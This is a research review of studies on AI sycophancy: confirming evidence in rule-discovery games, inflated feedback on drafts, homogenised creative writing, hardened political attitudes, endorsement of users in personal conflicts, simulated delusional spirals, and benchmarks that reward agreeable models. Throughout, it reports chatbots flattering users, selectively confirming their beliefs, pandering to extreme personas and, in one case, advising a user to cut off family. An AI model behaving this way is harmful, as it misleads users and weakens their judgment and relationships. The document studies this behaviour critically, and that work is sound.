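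Batista and Griffiths changed the game so that a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences. The hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. They recruited 557 people online, each of whom used one of five versions of the chatbot. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, gave their best guess at the rule and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100.

| Chatbot | How it chose the next sequence | Participants who found the rule |
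|---|---|---|
| Random | From a prepared list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To break the participant's rule but fit the true one | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction, except to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit both the participant's rule and the true one | 8.4% |
| Default | No instruction | 5.9% |

Confidence changed as the model predicts. Between the first and third rounds, it rose by an average of 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with random sequences. Yet about 70% of the people who saw random sequences failed to find the rule, so it seems much easier to weaken a false belief than to replace it with a true one.

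The discovery results are weaker than the confidence results. Comparing the confirming and disconfirming chatbots is the most direct test of whether contradiction helps, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = .143). The default chatbot did significantly worse than the disconfirming one only in a one-sided test (p = .043). Only the advantage of random sequences over the default chatbot was large and clear. This fits the mathematics, in which people learn from a fair sample of the truth rather than from contradiction itself. Batista and Griffiths' example of a disconfirming sequence, 2-8-14, disproves "goes up by two", but a participant could then adopt another rule that is too narrow, such as "goes up in equal steps".

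They also describe the default and confirming chatbots as statistically equivalent. But their test allowed discovery rates to differ by up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the default chatbot's rate, so it is weak evidence that the two were similar.

Uneven drop-out adds some doubt, since 16.1% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. If people who felt lost were the most likely to leave, the random group's discovery rate is too high. But drop-out is very unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if 16% of that group were also missing from the discovery figures and all of them had failed, the rate would still be about 25%, roughly four times the rate with the default chatbot.

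People using the default chatbot also did worse than those using the one instructed to flatter. The difference is roughly six people in groups of about a hundred, so it may be due to chance. Still, it doesn't support the idea that praise caused the harm, and the choice of examples may matter more.

A model may choose confirming examples even when it has no user to agree with. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave language models Wason's original task. The models proposed sequences for up to 45 turns and learned only whether each one fitted the hidden rule. In all eleven set-ups, they proposed between 1.4 and 7 times as many sequences that fitted their current guess as sequences that broke it. Among the models that reasoned before answering, prompts to consider opposites or alternatives raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

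GPT-5.1 may therefore have had a general tendency to test ideas by looking for examples that fit them. Its output would still be sycophantic under a definition based on outputs, since users saw evidence that fit their beliefs better than a fair sample would have. But training the chatbot to flatter less might not change this tendency.

The game differs from real research in two ways. Participants could not propose their own sequences, whereas a scientist can usually run another experiment. The true rule was also broader than most people's guesses, which makes confirming examples especially uninformative. When a guess is instead too broad, testing cases that should fit it can quickly turn up one that doesn't.

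### Praise for drafts and ideas

People doing creative work ask assistants whether a draft or an idea is any good. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants on such requests, using mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. They first asked for comments on each text, then asked again with an added sentence such as "I really like the argument" or "I did not write the poem". GPT-4 judged whether the new comments were more positive than the first ones. They usually were when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and the comments became more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

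In one pair of replies, Claude 2 commented on an argument that the sun looks white from space because sunlight contains all the visible colours. It called the argument strong and the premise accurate when the user liked the argument, but when the user disliked it, it called the premise flawed and denied that sunlight contains a true mix of visible wavelengths. The premise is correct, so the second reply gave a user who doubted a sound argument a false reason to reject it.

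Naveed and Fain repeated this test in 2026 on GPT-5.4-mini, the model behind their email experiment. The table shows how often the feedback was more positive with the added sentence than without it, excluding ties. If the sentence had no effect, the figure would be about 50%.

| Added sentence | Ordinary version | Told to put accuracy first | Told to be strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I really like…" | 94.7% | 65.2% | 90.4% |
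| "I wrote…" | 79.5% | 64.4% | 80.8% |
| "I did not write…" | 45.6% | 48.0% | 37.6% |
| "I really dislike…" | 2.2% | 7.1% | 1.1% |

The ordinary version inflated its feedback about as often as the version instructed to be sycophantic. The two had differed widely on factual questions, so a developer who tested only whether a model keeps its answers under pressure could miss feedback sycophancy. Instructions to put accuracy first reduced the inflation but did not eliminate it. Saying "I did not write this" barely changed the ordinary version's feedback, which makes it a fairly neutral way to ask for an opinion. The percentages reflect only the direction of each change, so a slightly warmer opening counts as much as a reversed verdict.

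The same study found no detectable harm to the emails that people revised. But a business plan or research proposal can be clear and well organised and still rest on a mistake, so grading revised proposals would be a harder test.

Excessive praise for an idea is also hard to identify. Batista and Griffiths described their own planned paper to Gemini 3 Pro, which called it "a strong, timely, and high-impact research topic". They went on to write the paper, so the praise was not obviously wrong. *Sycophantic Praise* grades praise by comparing it with the contribution, so a grader has to judge the work first. The worst score goes to lavish praise of weak or incorrect work, and the next worst to replies that overstate originality or importance, or that offer praise in place of needed criticism.

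Vague compliments are even harder to assess. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses the writer Guinzburg, who asked ChatGPT to evaluate her articles. ChatGPT described her writing with words such as "clear" and "intimate". These words are positive but give almost no information about a particular essay, so a writer can't use them to revise.

Users who suspect flattery sometimes ask for harsh criticism, which can cause other errors. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model summaries of results that each showed one of four patterns: a real effect, an apparent effect that disappeared in a further check, a clear absence of any effect, or a sample too small to tell. They varied the instructions and collected 480 reports, which an AI judge compared with the correct interpretation. When the instructions demanded brutal criticism, the model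 wrongly cast doubt on the real effect in 29 of 30 reports. It never did so when the instructions were neutral or asked for complete honesty.

Those instructions told the model to look only for weaknesses, so one-sided reports were to be expected. But the reports also reached the wrong conclusion, and a researcher who believed them might abandon a real finding. Requests to search for significance rarely led the model to overstate results. Across all 480 reports, the judge found that only five presented a result more favourably than the data allowed. With the small sample, every report that followed a request to search for significance reached a mistaken conclusion, usually because the model declared too confidently that there was no effect. Asking for honesty was safer, although 13% of those reports also misread the small sample.

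### Better stories that resemble each other

AI can also affect creative work by supplying ideas. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote without AI, another could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers could use AI.

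Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Usefulness ratings, which covered how well a story suited its audience and how publishable it seemed, rose by 3.7% and 9.0%. The gains went mainly to people who had scored low on a separate creativity test. With five ideas, their stories were rated about as highly as those of the most creative writers, whose ratings hardly changed.

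To measure variety, Doshi and Hauser converted each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings using cosine similarity. Stories by writers with access to AI were closer to the average of their group. Similarity rose by less than one point on a 100-point scale, but that was about 9–11% of the 8.1-point range among stories written without AI. The stories also moved toward the ideas GPT-4 had offered, which suggests that writers anchored on them.

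Doshi and Hauser describe something like a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI but readers as a group get less variety. Their experiment is good evidence of homogenisation, but sycophancy cannot explain it. GPT-4 supplied its ideas before the writers had shown it any of their own, so it had nothing to agree with.

Other studies have found similar convergence. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites work by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which each human essay added two to eight times as much to the variety of a collection as a GPT-4 essay did. That work compares human essays with essays written entirely by a model, so it probably overstates how much variety is lost when people use AI for only part of the writing.

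### How alike the models are

Writers may not escape this convergence by switching assistants, because different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests adapted from real conversations. Each model answered every request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers was almost as high, from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page.

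These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how answers with different ideas would score. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but they describe this as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined the same models' answers in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They found that two answers to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, because they shared a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, about 61% did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some convergence remains, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

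Models' metaphors for time were similarly uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 of them from 15 models and found that 80.5% compared time to a river, while the rest ranged from pickpockets to glaciers. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither team measured how often people would choose it. The models may be less varied than people, or they may be repeating what people usually write.

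The wording of a request also affects how varied the answers are. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid what most models would say, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so some of the added variety was in the phrasing.

### Narrowing one person and narrowing a group

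Sycophancy differs from homogenisation in that it can reduce the number of ideas each person considers without making different people's work more alike. Suppose one writer plans a story about a lighthouse keeper (idea A) and another plans one about a stolen violin (idea B). The table shows what three simplified assistants would do.

| Assistant | First writer considers | Second writer considers | Finished stories |
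|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring: praises and develops whatever the writer proposes | A | B | A and B |
| Standardising: suggests its favourite idea, C, to everyone | A and C | B and C | C and C |
| Challenging: points out weaknesses and suggests an alternative suited to each story | A, its weaknesses and D | B, its weaknesses and E | A or D, and B or E |

The mirroring assistant's praise may have kept the first writer from doubting A and looking for something better, a harm that comparing only the finished stories would not reveal. The standardising assistant gives each writer more to think about but leaves readers with two versions of one story. A challenging assistant can avoid both problems, but only if the alternatives it suggests depend on the writer's idea. If it objected to both A and B and recommended C each time, it would also standardise the stories.

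Real assistants can mirror a writer's idea and standardise the way it is written. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of dividing creative work between people and a model. Participants wrote short stories or proposed creative hypotheses, for instance about why stars might be disappearing one by one. People working alone suggested that aliens were draining the stars' energy, or that the world was an illusion whose artist was erasing the stars. Three answers from the model all involved some form of dark matter.

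Variety was lowest when the final text came straight from the model. When the model supplied ideas and people wrote the answers, their hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and their stories were only slightly less varied. Variety was lower in both tasks when the roles were reversed, with people supplying the ideas and the model writing the answers. An assistant that faithfully develops each person's idea may therefore make the results more alike. Some of the lost variety could be in style, since embeddings also reflect wording.

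Nguyen and colleagues also worked out how variety changes as more people adopt the same assistant. They measured it as the average difference between two randomly chosen pieces of work. If a share x of people use the assistant, then

variety = (1 − x)² × D₀ + x² × D₁ + 2x(1 − x) × D₀₁

where D₀ is the average difference between two people working without it, D₁ between two users, and D₀₁ between a user and a non-user. Take D₀ = 0.6, D₁ = 0.4 and D₀₁ = 0.6 as an invented example. Variety falls only from 0.60 to 0.55 when half the people adopt the assistant, then to 0.40 when everyone does. If D₀₁ is 0.7, because the assistant's ideas are unlike anything people would have thought of, variety rises at first and is back at 0.60 when half have adopted it. It still ends at 0.40. A small trial could thus miss most of the eventual loss, or even find a gain.

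The researchers calculated these changes by mixing work from separate groups, not by observing people who chose whether to use AI. In most settings, variety was higher when the assistant drew on five models and a range of personas. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), which extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by adding ten personas, likewise suggests that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same assistant rather than from AI itself.

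Variety can also change as people build on one another's work. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed stories through repeated rounds of writing. AI-only networks produced the most varied stories at first, but their variety declined. Networks that mixed people and AI gained variety and ended with more than either the AI-only or the human-only networks.

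Evidence that one person's range of ideas narrows comes mostly from research on fixation, the tendency to stay close to a familiar or early idea. According to *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), fixation can build up over a session as early ideas shape later ones. *FocusGen* (2026) cites an experiment in which people using AI image generators produced fewer and less varied ideas than people using traditional sources of inspiration. The AI's own images may have caused the fixation in that experiment. *FocusGen* also describes a limitation closer to mirroring, in which many design tools base their suggestions on the user's input and so keep the search inside the user's existing frame.

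An assistant can help people look beyond their initial framing of a problem without taking over the work. In *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025), designers worked with a system that made unexpected suggestions within a range they had chosen. One designer said that some of the surprising combinations led to the best results. Another had tried to ignore revenue, but learned from the system that extra advertising harmed user ratings less than expected. These are participants' impressions, and people may feel that they have explored widely when they haven't.

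There is some evidence from measured choices that even a fairly sycophantic assistant can widen what a person considers. The ordinary chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested mostly supported the user's initial leaning, yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than without it. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect. On tasks with a right answer, convergence may simply mean that more people have found it, but in stories it would leave readers with less to choose from.

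## Effects on beliefs, bias and exposure to other viewpoints

Convergence is welcome when a question has a right answer, such as the correct figure for a budget. Political and moral questions often have no right answer, and the usual worry is that agreeable assistants will drive people apart by confirming each person's own opinion. An assistant can harden a view by supplying facts that favour it, validating the person who holds it, or leaving out the other side. A sycophantic reply may do all three at once, which makes it hard to tell which one has the effect.

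In *AI Pandering* (2026), simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok. Each user had a political persona but never stated it outright. The chatbots recommended different news sources to users of different ideologies and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. In 60–90% of conversations, the chatbots moved toward the user's initial view, and the pandering was strongest with extreme personas. Because the users were simulated, only experiments with people can measure whether this pandering hardens users' beliefs.

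### Political attitudes

The Brookings briefing illustrated its claim that sycophancy reinforces bias but did not test it. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the claim with 3,285 Americans. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 people rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and then rated both again. One group used GPT-4o without special instructions, another used a version told to affirm their perspective, and a third a version told to question it. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and also covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

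Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic version raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, and the disagreeable version lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These shifts are small, though each came from a single brief conversation. Sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

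GPT-4o without special instructions did not make participants' views significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted it would. Views hardened when the researchers told a chatbot to be sycophantic, so an ordinary product may not have this effect. That probably depends on the product, since models differ greatly in how readily they side with a user in a policy dispute.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some of the sycophantic chatbots supported the user's view with facts, and others only affirmed it. The researchers divided the disagreeable chatbots in the same way. Among the chatbots that gave facts, the sycophantic ones left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable ones did. Among those that gave none, whether the chatbot agreed or disagreed made no detectable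 difference to how extreme people's attitudes were. Validation instead affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

The selective evidence seems to change minds, while the warmth makes the experience pleasant. A developer who removed the compliments but kept the selective evidence might make a chatbot that people like less but that polarises them just as much. The result also fits Batista and Griffiths' hypothesis-testing model, in which true but selected examples are enough to make a rational person overconfident. However, the study compared agreeing chatbots with disagreeing ones, so the gap may be due as much to opposing facts softening attitudes as to supporting facts hardening them.

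People could protect themselves by discounting one-sided evidence only if they noticed that it was one-sided. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, even though the researchers had instructed both to take a side.

### Personal conflicts

A quarrel with a friend has another side too, and the friend is not in the conversation to present it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study in *Science*, first measured how often 11 models from 2024 and 2025 endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful actions such as forging a signature. Their measure was

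action endorsement rate = answers that endorse the action ÷ (answers that endorse it + answers that explicitly do not)

According to the study's summary, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The figure appears to be a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the paper's chart shows the models averaging 48 points above that. This puts the models at about 87%, more than twice the human rate, whereas a 48% relative increase would put them at only 58%. Briefly's *Chats with sycophantic AI make you less kind to others*, a summary of news coverage, also reports that people endorsed about 40% of actions and most models more than 80%.

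The 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which do not measure quite the same thing. The 51 comes from the forum posts, where the human rate is zero because Cheng and colleagues selected posts that readers had condemned. The 47 is the rate at which the models endorsed harmful actions, with no human rate subtracted.

The measure also leaves out every answer that took no explicit position. For a typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 answers about harmful actions remained, so a 47% endorsement rate means the model explicitly approved of roughly one harmful action in ten. Many of the excluded answers may still have implied approval, for instance by helping with the plan. In the preprint of the same study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), models still endorsed actions much more often than people did when these answers were counted in other ways.

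Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum, in which readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that sided either with them or with the forum's readers. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed participants' average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with the other replies.

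| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had read a non-sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

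These effects are much larger than the political ones, but the chatbots also differed sharply. In the live conversations, one chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compares approval with condemnation. The researchers had chosen ambiguous conflicts from the participants' own lives, and nobody established who had been at fault, so the condemnation may sometimes have been as unwarranted as the approval. The imagined conflicts are better in this respect because the forum's verdict provides an independent standard.

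#### Tone and the missing perspective

In the first of the imagined-conflict experiments, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in two styles, warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it did not change the effect of the sycophantic content. A chatbot that endorses a user's behaviour in a neutral tone can apparently be as persuasive as a warm one.

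Cheng and colleagues changed only the tone of each reply, so their result concerns how readers respond. It does not conflict with the earlier results on warmth training, because that training changed what the models claimed.

Participants trusted a reply more when they were told a person had written it, but sycophancy swayed their judgments about equally whether they were told the reply came from a person or an AI. Sycophancy swayed them more when they saw the adviser as objective, and some described the sycophantic chatbots as "fair" or "honest".

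The sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider how that person saw the conflict. For example, a reply to someone who had cancelled on a friend might mention the user's need for rest but not the friend who had been waiting. This omission may matter more than the replies' tone. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it narrows the user's attention and makes an apology less likely, which is plausible but comes from an exploratory analysis. To test it, they would have to add the other person's perspective to a reply that still took the user's side, and see whether people became more willing to make amends.

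### A neutral comparison over three weeks

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. They used a neutral version because, if a sycophantic chatbot leaves people surer of themselves than a disapproving one, either chatbot could be responsible for the difference. The team includes researchers from both the warmth-training study and the *Science* study.

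In their longest experiment, researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a control group without one. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm.

Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one had no detectable effect on intellectual humility (d = 0.01) or on how people rated themselves against the average person (d = 0.06). Here d is the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. People were more certain of their perspective after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after the challenging one, but no more certain than after the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other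 person more or consider that person's perspective less than a neutral conversation did.

These results suggest that much of the gap in the *Science* study may have come from the disapproving chatbot, which gave people reasons to doubt themselves. The evidence is inconclusive, because blaming someone differs from refusing to apologise, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not repeat the original measures. Cheng and colleagues also found that readers often took neutral replies as implicit approval. If that happened here, the neutral chatbot was mildly sycophantic too, and a small difference between it and the sycophantic chatbot would be unsurprising.

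The effects were clearer on how people viewed others as a source of advice. In an experiment with 592 people, those who had discussed a personal situation with the sycophantic chatbot expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand it would take more effort (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.26). People who then don't talk to a friend may miss a different view of the situation, since a friend who knows it is often the person most likely to offer one.

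Over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot (d = 0.20). This difference is modest. Assuming roughly normal ratings, a randomly chosen user of the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic one about 56% of the time. The groups did not differ in how much time they spent with others, so there was no sign that the sycophantic chatbot's users had withdrawn from people who might disagree with them.

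Of these experiments, only this one tracked people for weeks. Rathje and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues measured attitudes soon after a conversation, so their results do not show whether the changes lasted until the next day. In the three-week experiment, certainty stayed flat or fell slightly from one conversation to the next. But the chatbot kept no memory between conversations and the topics varied, so the experiment does not show what happens when someone repeatedly returns to the same belief.

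### How a false belief could feed on itself

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes an accountant, Eugene Torres, who started using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed that the universe around him was false, and he cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations led to outlandish beliefs. Case reports cannot show how often this happens or whether the person would have become deluded anyway. Chandra and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether sycophancy could mislead even a perfectly rational person.

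They simulate a user who is unsure about a yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation vaccines are safe, but the user starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing "safe" or "dangerous" with the probability they currently give to each.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the falsehood.
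3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it gives whatever report best supports the user's stated opinion, even if it has to make the report up. Otherwise it picks one piece at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot always picks at random.

The number π is the chatbot's degree of sycophancy. Each report that vaccines are dangerous multiplies the user's odds on that belief by

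(3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5

and each report that they are safe divides the odds by 1.5. A user who starts at even odds will therefore be more than 99% sure of the falsehood after hearing 12 more reports for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral if it happens within 100 rounds, and they ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy.

Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They were already significantly more common at π = 0.1 and occurred in half of the conversations at π = 1. A chatbot that invented evidence at random also misled some users, but fewer than a sycophantic one, because its inventions did not depend on the user's opinion. With a sycophantic chatbot, a user who leans toward the falsehood states it more often, receives more support for it and leans further.

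#### Truthful chatbots and informed users

Banning invented evidence reduces the problem without removing it. Take a chatbot that always picks the true piece of evidence that best suits the user. If the user says vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot can find support unless both pieces point to safety, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. If the user says they are safe, it reports danger only when both pieces point that way, which has a probability of (2/5)², or 16%. For a user whose belief in the falsehood is q,

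chance that the next report supports the falsehood = 0.64q + 0.16(1 − q)

When the user's confidence in the false claim (q) is 50%, the chance that the next report is misleading is 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. This chance rises with q and passes 50% when q reaches about 71%. About 9% of users would receive three misleading reports at the start of a conversation, which would raise q to 77%. From then on, true evidence tends to move these users further from the truth.

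Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to estimate how much. Spirals became much rarer, but were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when π, the level of sycophancy, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that range, spirals declined because constant agreement is easy to detect. For these informed users, a chatbot that selected true facts was more dangerous than one that invented them, probably because selection is harder to detect.

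#### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation shows that a user can spiral even when the chatbot never lies and the user reasons carefully. It involved no human participants, so it cannot measure how often ordinary users spiral. The simulated user hears about the question only from the chatbot, for up to 100 rounds, while most people also have friends, newspapers and their own experience. The researchers chose the strength of the evidence and the user's starting belief of 50% arbitrarily. They report that a user who starts more confident in the truth spirals less often, although the comparison between chatbots stays the same.

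They also treat π of 50–70% as realistic, based on the benchmark SycEval, which can count justified changes of mind as sycophancy.

A stubborn person who gives a chatbot's reports little weight would be harder to mislead than the uninformed user in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, who reasons perfectly but from a false assumption about the chatbot. Their ideal reasoner is therefore not quite the upper bound on people's resistance that they describe. The stubborn person would also learn less from an accurate chatbot. The simulation is most convincing as a warning about people who rely on one assistant for a question they keep returning to. It does not cover other features of these cases, such as withdrawal from friends.

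### Chatbots that moderate views or correct them

Several experiments have found that conversations with chatbots make people better informed or less divided. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 people in the UK researched climate change, immigration, criminal justice or COVID-19 policy with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both methods increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones, by nearly the same amount.

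In another experiment with 1,711 people, the same team told some versions of GPT-4o to support the user's existing beliefs and others to be persuasive. Neither instruction had a detectable effect on what people believed. The estimated effect was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.12. This interval extends beyond ±0.05, the range the team had set as too small to matter, so the data do not rule out a small effect.

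The findings of Luettgau and colleagues differ less from those of Rathje and colleagues than they appear to. Luettgau and colleagues mainly asked whether people believed particular facts, and someone can learn accurate facts while growing more attached to a policy. They also measured extremism, but counted a change only when a person's answer crossed the midpoint of the scale, so they would have missed a mild supporter becoming a fervent one. The task may also matter, because people researching a topic ask questions, whereas people discussing their opinion give the chatbot something to agree with.

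By supplying evidence, chatbots can weaken false beliefs as well as reinforce them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), cited by Cheng and colleagues, found that dialogues with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. This finding does not show that a chatbot will correct a user who has come looking for support.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested a fairly ordinary chatbot that was more likely to agree than to disagree with people in all 30 decision tasks. It still brought people's choices closer together and did not polarise their confidence. However, most of the tasks did not test political identity, and people may give up a view about stock levels more easily than one about abortion.

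The effect of agreement on polarisation may also depend on who appears to be agreeing. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports on a preregistered experiment with American partisans. Taken together, conversations that defied expectations, through disagreement from the participant's own side or agreement from the other side, reduced polarisation compared with conversations that confirmed expectations. If agreement from an opponent can help to reduce hostility, agreement alone is a poor predictor of polarisation.

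*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses a different standard, the deliberative poll, in which citizens discuss an issue in depth and then give their opinions again. It finds some association between opinion changes in those polls and opinion changes after conversations with six language models. This suggests that the models' influence partly resembles that of informed discussion, although the average could hide a minority of users whose views hardened.

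The journalist Burn-Murdoch made a stronger claim in the *Financial Times* article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He used tens of thousands of survey responses to test how popular chatbots shape political conversations, and concluded that all of them nudge people away from extreme positions. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis questionable by the standards of social science. The claim also fits poorly with *AI Pandering*, which found the most pandering toward extreme personas. Differences in how the chatbot learns the user's politics, and over how many turns, may explain part of the discrepancy.

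Ordinary political use also differs from a debate about gun control. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seeking information, writing and processing documents made up 89.5% of users' political messages. Someone who wants help with a tax form expresses little opinion for the model to echo, so the average effect on political attitudes may be smaller than in the experiments. But these uses can still involve bias. For example, a person who asks for a persuasive letter about a planned housing estate will receive arguments for one side.

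### The range of views in a population

These experiments measure how extreme or certain individuals are, or how far apart two groups are, but none measures how diverse a population's views become when many people use agreeable assistants. *DeliberationBench*, for instance, defines partisan polarisation as the difference between the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans, which can shrink while views also become less diverse.

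Suppose four people place themselves at 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a scale of support for a policy, with the lower two belonging to one party and the upper two to another. The party averages are 30 and 70, 40 points apart. If a moderating chatbot moves everyone to 50, the gap disappears and all four people hold the same view. If sycophantic chatbots push each person 10 points away from the centre, the gap grows to 60, but there are still four distinct views. As in creative work, each person can encounter a narrower range of views without the range across the population shrinking. A chatbot that draws everyone toward the centre would probably homogenise opinion more than one that flatters them.

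*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) provides the closest evidence about a population. It compared comments on one online platform before and after the release of ChatGPT. Afterwards, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments became more conservative. The change was concentrated among less active users, whose comments also grew longer and showed stronger signs of AI assistance. More active users polarised little, and their comments became less toxic and hostile.

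This fits the idea that AI helps people express views they already hold, but it does not isolate the effect of sycophancy. A tool that only turned rough notes into a clear argument could make comments more partisan without changing the commenters' opinions. To tell the difference, researchers would need to track commenters' beliefs as well as their comments, and compare people whose assistants agreed with them more or less readily.

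## How satisfaction-based benchmarks can reward sycophancy

Small effects on each user would matter less if developers had a clear reason to remove sycophancy from their products. The Brookings briefing argued that they may have a reason to keep it, because they judge their models partly by how much people like the answers. The argument has four premises:

1. Users often prefer answers that agree with them.
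2. They often fail to notice what the agreement costs them.
3. A satisfaction-based benchmark counts this preference as quality.
4. Developers use such benchmarks to decide which models to release.

If all four hold, a developer can end up choosing the more sycophantic of two models without meaning to.

### What users prefer and what they notice

When people can compare assistants directly, more of them choose the sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people hold short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, but a leaderboard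 vote would not show this because it records only which chatbot they chose.

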